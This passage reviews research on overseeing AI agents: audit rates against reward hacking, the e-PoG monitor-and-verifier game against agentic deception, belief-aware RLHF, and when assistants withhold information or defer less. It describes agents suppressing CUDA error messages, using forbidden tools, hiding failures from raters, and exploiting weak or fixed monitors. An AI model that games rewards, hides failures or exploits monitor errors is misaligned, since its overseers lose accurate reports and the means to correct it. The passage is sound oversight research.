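| One third | Single attempts at random | 46% to 56% |
| One third | Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| One third | Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| One fifth | Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| One tenth | Groups with the fewest passes first | 40% and 45% |

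The deterrence condition predicts that the random audits would fail. Cheating on a problem the model would otherwise fail gains 3 points, and getting caught loses 6. At an audit rate of one third, the expected loss is 2 points, less than the gain.

With the same number of audits per passing attempt, auditing was much more effective when it targeted groups in which few attempts passed. GRPO reinforces a passing attempt with a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but only 0.25 if 15 pass, so catching a cheat matters most when few others pass. In the early steps, audits of these groups also found cheating in 55% to 63% of the attempts they checked, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups.

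The size of the penalty also mattered. In a separate comparison, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. The final cheating rate was 0.04% when a caught attempt received a reward of −2.5, and 46% when it received 0.5, the same as a failed attempt. If every passing attempt in a group is a cheat and all of them receive the failing reward, all 16 attempts have the same reward, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

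But dividing by the spread also limits what a large penalty can do. However low its reward, a single attempt in a group of 16 can't get a weight below −3.75, so a penalty of 1,100 would have almost the same effect as one of 110. When one attempt is close to that limit, the other 15 get about 0.25 each, including any cheats that escaped the audit.

An example from the paper shows how this undermines the condition. Four of eight attempts are cheats, and developers audit 28% of passing attempts, scaling up the penalty so that its average is the same as under a full audit. The average push towards cheating is +0.47 without audits, −0.47 with a full audit and +0.02 with the scaled penalty, so the partial audits barely discourage cheating. In another test, on the programming problems, developers audited 40% of passing attempts, with an expected loss of about 6 points, twice the gain. Audits of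 whole groups still failed to suppress cheating in both runs, and audits of single attempts failed in one of two.

Without the division by the spread, the scaled penalty worked and kept cheating below 1%. However, the models solved a share of new problems 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with targeted audits. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to randomness in the training signal. The loss makes rare audits with huge penalties less attractive than the deterrence condition suggests.

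The evidence comes from short training runs of models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and it depends on the full tests always being right. A model could exploit any errors in those tests. Tests can also miss poor work that isn't outright cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of coding models, describes separate audits of models under pressure to pass more tests. Without an additional grader during training, the models increasingly wrote code that discarded errors or relaxed its own checks.

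### Accusations that need evidence

Automated monitors can make it affordable to audit every run, which avoids the difficulties of sampling. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, propose a system of this kind called e-PoG, published in November 2026. It treats oversight as a game between an agent and a monitor, with a verifier as referee. One round works like this:

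1. The agent carries out a task and gets a reward based on the part of the run that the evaluator sees.
2. The monitor reads the whole trajectory. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, which must quote the agent's behaviour, quote one to four pieces of evidence and explain in a sentence why they show dishonesty.
3. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record. A language model, the verifier, then judges whether they support the accusation and gives it a score from −1 to 1.
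4. The monitor receives the score as its reward. If the score is positive, the system multiplies it by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

Developers train the monitor and the agent in turn, while the verifier stays fixed. They update the monitor several times for each agent update so that it can keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

For tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, the researchers argue that any weight above 1 makes deception unprofitable. This assumes that audits cover every run and detect every deception. If they detect only 91% of deceptions, the weight has to exceed 1.1. Even then, the verifier gives only 0.5 to an accusation that is substantially right but imprecise, in which case a weight of 1.1 would remove only about half of the gain from deception.

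### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems describe an equilibrium, in which the monitor always makes the highest-scoring accusation and the agent responds with its best policy. An equilibrium is faithful if the monitor identifies deception correctly and the agent does not deceive.

Theorem 1 assumes that the verifier is perfect and that an honest policy achieves the highest true return. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium is faithful if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds the extra advantage it gets from misjudgment. In the CUDA example, raters overrate the error-suppressing agent by 1.5 and judge the honest installer correctly, so the theorem requires an expected penalty above 1.5. A penalty above 1 would be enough here, because the deceptive agent also gives up half a point of true return, which the theorem's condition ignores.

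Theorem 2 allows the verifier to make mistakes. A perfect verifier gives the monitor c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no problem and −c for anything else. The result still holds if the verifier's expected score is always within c/2 of the perfect one and the penalties remain large enough after allowing for the errors. If c = 1 and the expected score can be off by 0.4, a correct report of no problem scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6, so the monitor still does better by being honest. If it can be off by 0.6, the false accusation could score higher.

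Neither theorem guarantees good work. An agent might openly attempt a CUDA installation that will probably fail, in order to reassure a suspicious rater. This deceives nobody, so e-PoG doesn't penalise it and the overjustification remains. To correct that too, an audit would have to replace the rating with the run's true value.

The paper also proves that training reaches such an equilibrium under strong technical assumptions, but it describes achieving this with real language models as an open problem.

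### Results in three environments

In the role-playing environment, the agent reads in a private work log that it has made a serious mistake or done something wrong on purpose. A user who knows only the consequences then asks what happened. In SearchQA, the agent has to answer questions using a web search and name its sources, but it also has access to a forbidden tool that supplies the right answer. In WebShop, it has to buy a suitable product from a catalogue of 1.18 million and has access to two forbidden tools that make this easier.

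Li, Liu and colleagues compared e-PoG with training for task reward alone, training that added general safety data, and an agent that monitored itself. They also tried two monitors that stayed fixed during training, one that gave only a verdict and one that made the same kind of accusation as in e-PoG. The table omits the results for safety data and self-monitoring. Success counts only if the agent used no forbidden tool.

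| Agent | Training | Deceptive answers in role-playing | Success in SearchQA | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Task reward only | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Fixed monitor, verdicts | 86.7% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| | Fixed monitor, accusations | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| | e-PoG | 6.3% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Task reward only | 76.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| | Fixed monitor, verdicts | 80.0% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
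| | Fixed monitor, accusations | 22.4% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| | e-PoG | 9.4% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Fixed monitor, verdicts | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| | Fixed monitor, accusations | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| | e-PoG | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

In SearchQA, agents trained for task reward alone used the forbidden tool in almost every episode, while agents trained with e-PoG almost never did. On average across the three agents, e-PoG reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0 percentage points and raised success by 15.3 points in SearchQA and 39.8 in WebShop, compared with the best alternative for each agent. The WebShop gain varied widely between models. For Qwen3-8B, the largest, success was only 5.4 points higher with e-PoG than with the fixed monitor that made accusations.

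The role-playing results are the least certain. The published spread around e-PoG's deception rates is 17 to 19 points, at least about twice the rates themselves. The language model GPT-5.6-sol scored the answers and disagreed with people in 6.7% of 480 checked samples, which is about as high as the deception rates it measured under e-PoG. Training for task reward did not always make agents more deceptive. It lowered Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69.0% to 30.9%.

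The other two environments deliberately included tempting tools that were labelled as forbidden, so a monitor could quote both the rule and the violation. In SearchQA, agents trained for task reward alone used the forbidden tool in nearly every episode but concealed this in only 5% to 15%. The results therefore show that e-PoG can stop open rule-breaking, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop an agent from hiding a subtle flaw in a long program, which a monitor might not recognise. No human raters took part in training, and no agent had more than about 8 billion parameters.

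### The verifier's mistakes

The researchers also changed or removed parts of the verifier.

| Verifier | Success without the forbidden tool | True accusations rejected | False accusations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% | 24.3% | 6.9% |
| No structured comparison of claim and evidence | 41.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
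| No check of quotations | 0.0% | 2.5% | 50.6% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 0.0% | 87.1% | 0.0% |

Without the check of quotations, the verifier approved 50.6% of the monitor's false accusations. If approval is worth 1 and rejection −1, a false accusation then scored about 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 for correctly reporting no problem. Honest agents could therefore expect penalties too, and agents used the forbidden tool in 99.9% of episodes. Without step-by-step reasoning, the verifier rejected most true accusations, so cheating went unpunished.

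The paper compares these error rates with the bound in Theorem 2. It estimates the error as twice the larger of the two rates, because a wrong verdict moves the score from one end of the scale to the other. The bound of c/2 therefore corresponds to an error rate of 25%, and the Gemma verifier is just below that at 24.3%. But the theorem requires the bound to hold for every possible run and accusation, while the measured rates are averages. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time overall could still be wrong every time about one kind of deception, and training would favour that kind.

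### Fixed and adaptive monitors

Under the fixed monitor that gave verdicts, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that once some deceptive runs pass a fixed monitor, training reinforces them until they dominate. This agrees with the results of Wong and colleagues. A developer who stopped measuring early could therefore mistake a temporary fall for success. Audits that are too rare can produce the same pattern. In one run by Li, Wang and colleagues, auditing one tenth of passing attempts with heavy penalties kept cheating near 2% for a while, but it later rose above 40%.

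The fixed monitor that made accusations was identical to e-PoG except that it did not learn, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that adapting helps. For Qwen3-8B in role-playing, deception was 96.6% with the fixed monitor and 7.2% with the adaptive one.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers first train an auditor against a model that tries to exploit the reward, then freeze the auditor while they train the real agent. The paper argues that the auditor will withstand ordinary training because it has already faced stronger pressure. Developers multiply the agent's reward by the auditor's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the answer is genuine. If the reward is positive, however, detection can at most remove an exploit's gain, which Li, Wang and colleagues found was often not enough.

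The monitor in e-PoG adapts during training, but the verifier stays fixed, so the agent can still learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. There should be fewer of these, because checking whether quotations support an accusation is easier than finding deception in a long agent run. But if the verifier consistently rejects true accusations of one kind, further training of the monitor won't get the agent penalised for that behaviour.

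The researchers also had a smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, oversee the Qwen3-8B agent. It caught less during training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. The agent's deception rate in role-playing was 5.6%, and its success rates were 47.8% in SearchQA and 85.2% in WebShop. The verifier still had 8 billion parameters, as many as the agent, so the experiment doesn't show that weaker models alone could oversee a stronger one.

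Any such monitor also needs a complete record that the agent can't alter. In e-PoG, an accusation fails unless its evidence appears word for word in the record. If an agent suppresses the errors from a CUDA installation, the monitor can quote the command that did so but not the discarded error message. It could therefore prove that the agent hid the errors, but not that the installation had failed.

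## How much has to be revealed, and is withholding ever right?

Some facts about a run will stay hidden whatever developers do. For example, no monitor can quote an error message that the agent discarded. Developers can still change how the learning algorithm interprets the ratings without changing what the rater sees. Ordinary RLHF treats a high rating as approval of what the agent did, but an algorithm given the rater's beliefs could treat the rating as approval of what the rater thought the agent did.

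Lang and colleagues worked out how much such an algorithm could learn about a rater's values if it had unlimited comparisons and knew exactly what the rater saw and believed.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose two trajectories produce the same log, and the rater considers them equally likely. If the rater's choices show that the log is worth 4, the trajectories' true returns must average 4. They could be 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or −100 and 108, and no comparison with other logs of these runs would show which.

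Theorem 5.2 states this in general. Let G be the true return function, which lists the true returns of all trajectories. Another return function, G̃, leads to exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ.

As before, the constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. B is a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Its kernel, ker B, contains every set of changes to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. For example, it contains the change that adds 4 to the return of one of the two trajectories above and subtracts 4 from the return of the other.

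Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function it can produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must satisfy both conditions. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the rater's choices determine every return, up to the constant.

The condition on Γ helps because the same state occurs in many trajectories, and changing its reward changes the return of all of them. If the rater can identify some of those trajectories from their logs, comparisons involving them can rule out the change.

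### The two installations again

This is why the NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a silent log could mean a silent success or no attempt. Three other runs have logs with only one possible meaning. In the first, the agent stops at once. In the second, it tries to install NumPy without Python and visibly fails. In the third, it installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy. Comparing the first two runs shows how much a failure lowers a run's value. Adding that amount back to the value of the third run gives the value of installing Python and stopping.

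The algorithm can then solve for x, the value of a silent success. The pessimistic rater gives a silent success a probability of 0.1 and values the silent log at 0.5 more than Python alone, so 0.1x = 0.5 and x = 5. The optimistic rater gives it a probability of 0.9 and values the log at 4.5 more, so 0.9x = 4.5 and x is again 5. Ordinary RLHF would learn a different mistake from each rater, but here the choices of both raters lead to the same true value. This fails only if a rater thinks a silent success is impossible, since that rater's choices then contain no information about x.

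In the CUDA example, the rater's choices leave the value of a successful installation ambiguous. Success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other run contains either kind of success. The rater values both at 10, but the algorithm learns only that their average is 10, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater considers them equally likely, the choices also fit a value of 20 for success with suppression and 0 for success with normal logging.

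Suppose the algorithm settles on those values and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 7, while normal logging appears to be worth 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5. The agent learns to hide its failures even though the algorithm has a perfect model of the rater's belief.

A second rater with the same values but a different belief would remove this particular gap (this calculation is not in the paper). If that rater thought suppression only 20% likely after a success, the two values x and y would have to satisfy both 0.5x + 0.5y = 10 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 10, so both must be 10.

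Lang and colleagues compared an ordinary algorithm with a belief-aware one in four simulations. They used a synthetic rater, gave the algorithms the rater's exact choice probabilities, and set the penalties for concealment and for verbose logs to 1.

| Example | Success rate | Rater's reading of silence | Ordinary algorithm | Belief-aware algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
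| CUDA | 0.1 | 90% hidden failure | Installs with normal logging | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 90% silent success | Stops after Python | Installs silently (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 10% silent success | Installs with a verbose log | Installs silently (best) |

The ordinary algorithm never found the best action, while the belief-aware one found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. Therefore, only the NumPy results show the method working as intended.

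Modelling the rater's belief can even make the result worse when several return functions fit the rater's choices. In another of the paper's examples, some of these functions lead to worse policies than the one ordinary RLHF selects. The paper suggests looking for algorithms that act conservatively in such cases, but does not develop one.

A belief-aware algorithm also corrects only the agent. In the last row of the table, the agent does what the rater wants, but the rater still underestimates its work by 2.25 on average. The rater could then install NumPy a second time or replace a good agent.

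### When the assumed belief is wrong

Developers could at best estimate a rater's belief. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in the estimate when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed table of beliefs differs from the real one by at most ρ, the error in the learned return function is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖G‖ measures the overall size of the true returns and Q depends on the real table of beliefs. Halving the error in the belief therefore halves the bound. But Q can be large when the rater's belief barely distinguishes between different return functions.

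In the NumPy example, suppose the algorithm overestimates the probability of a silent success by 0.02. For the optimist, it calculates the value of a silent success as 4.5/0.92 = 4.89, close to the true value of 5. For the pessimist, it calculates 0.5/0.12 = 4.17. If its estimate for the pessimist is above 0.125 instead of the true 0.1, the calculated value falls below 4, the value of a verbose success, and training selects the verbose log again.

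No one has such a table for real raters, and Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs differ from person to person. Developers can't infer a rater's beliefs from the rater's choices either. A rater who gives a silent success a 10% chance and values it at 5 rates the silent log the same as one who gives it a 50% chance and values it at 1. Developers would need other evidence, such as raters' answers when asked what they think happened.

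### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic model, in which people think about features of a run, such as whether the agent grasped the ball, and not about whole trajectories. The true return and the rater's valuation of an observation are then

G(s) = Σ λ(s, f) × R(f) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, f) × R(f),

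summed over all features f. R(f) is how much the rater likes the feature, λ(s, f) is how strongly it is present in trajectory s, and ε(o, f) is how strongly the rater believes it to be present after seeing observation o.

The simulated robot held its hand in front of an object, and the rater believed it had grasped the object. If the algorithm takes that belief into account, it can attribute the good rating to grasping and reward real grasps from then on. The model also covers people who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads every line of an attempted proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct.

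Features can remove the ambiguity in the CUDA example. Suppose that, apart from the drivers, the rater cares only about whether CUDA works, whether the installation is broken and whether the agent concealed a failure. The two kinds of success then have the same features, so both must be worth 10. A visible failure shows that a broken installation is worth −5. A rater who is 50% suspicious values the CUDA step at −3 when the log is silent, so concealment must be worth −1, because 0.5 × (−5 − 1) = −3.

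Much here depends on the list of features. If the rater also minded suppressed errors in successful runs, no feature on the list would represent that, and the algorithm would wrongly attribute the lower ratings to CUDA itself.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough, meaning that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes in after some observation. They also show that developers don't need the rater's exact list of features and can use a broader model instead, if it has no ambiguity of its own and can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows.

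They suggest building such a model from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots), whose internal representations might contain the features people use. The proposal is preliminary and comes from a theoretical paper. It would also need a good account of what raters believe when they are mistaken, which is harder to produce than a list of what they care about.

### Which facts to reveal

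If all trajectories that produce the same log have the same true return, it doesn't matter how likely the rater thinks each one is. The observed return is the rater's average over the trajectories they consider possible, so it equals the true return as long as they consider only trajectories that could have produced the log. Ordinary RLHF then optimizes for the right policy without a model of the rater's beliefs.

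Raters therefore need the facts that distinguish trajectories of different value, which may be far less than the full record. In the CUDA example, a line stating whether the installation succeeded, failed or never took place is enough. Raters don't need to know whether the agent suppressed errors in a successful run, because they value successful runs with and without suppressed errors equally. A belief-aware algorithm would need that fact too, unless developers told it that both kinds of success were equally good.

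Developers have to know what raters value before they can choose the right facts to show them, but training is partly meant to find that out. They can start with facts that would change almost anyone's verdict, such as failed steps, deleted files and documents the agent never opened. They can then use full audits to find out which other facts change people's ratings.

### An assistant that filters a list

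An assistant that shares a person's goals might still have reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a model in which a person and an assistant receive the same payoff, so the assistant, unlike an agent in RLHF, gains nothing from looking good. The payoff depends on the person's preferences, which the assistant doesn't know at first, and each may see things the other can't.

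In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

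The paper's main example has the opposite result. A person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some are compatible with the machine's other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The person then installs a version from the list and gets 1 if it is compatible and 0 if it isn't. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a person with the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the person always succeeds.

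Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have achieved the same effects while giving the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state. Someone with the full list of versions could produce the shortened list, but not the reverse, so removing versions counts as interference. Every optimal solution in this example requires interference.

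Under a classic theorem, free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it. The theorem doesn't apply here because a second party knows something the decision-maker doesn't. The person learns less from the shortened list about which versions exist, but more about which ones work.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the list which versions are compatible. They prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference in this broader sense, which extends the classic theorem to two cooperating parties.

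The assistant also has no need to interfere with single actions if it has no private information or can send messages freely. In the example, it could leave the list alone and tell the person which versions are compatible. The proof assumes that sending messages has no downside and that the person understands them, and the paper notes that neither assumption always holds in practice.

### Learning preferences and preventing mistakes

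The assistant can also have reason to interfere when it lacks information itself. In another example, a person chooses between two CPU machines on a cluster, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor, and mildly prefers one brand. The person cares more about whether a machine is built for CPUs or GPUs, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for them.

Suppose the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type of computer is worth 10 later, with each preference equally likely. If the display is accurate, the person gets the favoured brand, but the assistant has to guess the type, so the total averages 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant falsely shows one computer as a graphics machine, the person's choice reveals the preferred type. The person then gets the right brand only half the time, so the total averages 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

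This is more troubling than the filtered list, because the person ends up believing something false. It is also avoidable if both sides can send messages, since the person can then state the preference and the assistant has no reason to interfere. The paper's defence is that asking about every decision would be cumbersome.

Withholding detail can also help because people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary states only which setting is better, so the person knows only that the better one is worth 4 on average. The person chooses by the same formula that describes raters' mistakes, with β = 1.

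With the manual, the person picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With the summary, the difference always appears to be 4, the person errs 1.8% of the time, and the average payoff is 3.93. The classic theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the person always picks the best option.

The gain is under 2%, and it depends on the formula. The whole effect comes from the person being less careful when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The paper also shows that withholding backfires in such cases if the person is erratic enough, because knowing when the stakes are high then improves even a rough choice.

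In a simulation of the trade-off between helping and interfering, a person picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can't communicate, but it can hide products. The table gives average payoffs, calculated from the paper's set-up, for two extreme kinds of person when the assistant sees the second number for two products.

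| Products hidden | Person who chooses at random | Person who always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant should hide all but one product from someone who chooses at random, which means making the choice for them. If the person chooses carefully, hiding one product helps slightly, but hiding more than two does harm because it wastes the person's own information. In the paper's simulation, hiding products was purely harmful when the assistant had no private information.

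### Asking for permission less often

Giving people more information can also change how much control they have. In the off-switch game, an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the assistant and the person know different things. It finds that even when the person is perfectly rational, the best assistant sometimes avoids leaving the decision to them, and that it can defer less when they are better informed.

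A small example, not taken from that paper, shows how this can happen. An assistant may install an update on a production server or on a test machine, with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person sees the result of a preliminary check, which is equally likely to be clean, a warning or an error. Not installing the update is worth 0, and installing it has these values:

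| Machine | Clean | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production server | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Test machine | 3 | 3 | −1 |

If the display shows only whether there was an error, the best arrangement is for the assistant always to ask and the person to approve unless there was an error. This arrangement is worth 1.67 on average.

Now the display also shows warnings. The person should refuse after a warning if the machine is the production server, but can't tell which machine it is. If the assistant kept asking about both, the person would also block useful updates to the test machine. It is now best for the assistant to ask only about the production server and update the test machine without asking. The average rises to 2.5, but the person decides only half as often.

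If the assistant could tell the person which machine it was, asking every time would again be best, with an average payoff of 2.67. Better information on one side can therefore reduce human control if the other side still can't share what it knows. A higher payoff doesn't guarantee that people keep the final decision, so developers who want that have to require it separately.

### Why hidden failures are different

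None of these results justifies an agent hiding its failures from raters. They describe an assistant that already has the right goals and follows the best policy for them, and developers collect ratings because they can't yet assume either.

The information withheld is also different. Removing an incompatible version takes away an option that would have failed, and the person still learns everything the choice depends on. Hiding a failed installation from a rater withholds information the rater needs to judge how the run went. And if the agent can write a closing message, hiding something isn't its only way to communicate.

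A useful test is whether the withholding would still work if the person knew about it. A list of CUDA versions is just as helpful with the note "incompatible versions removed". But if a rater knew that an agent always attempted the installation and suppressed every error message, the rater could infer from a log that didn't mention CUDA that the installation had failed, so hiding the error would gain nothing.

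Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can still form accurate probabilities when the assistant withholds information, though with more uncertainty. If the policy keeps changing, the person also has to know where it started and how it changes. Raters of an agent in training lack that knowledge.

The results support short displays. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already search the web and return only summaries, and few users would want every page. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they have withheld something and let users override that choice. For raters, this means a brief view with the full record one click away. Developers would set the rule for what the view omits, and the agent couldn't change it.
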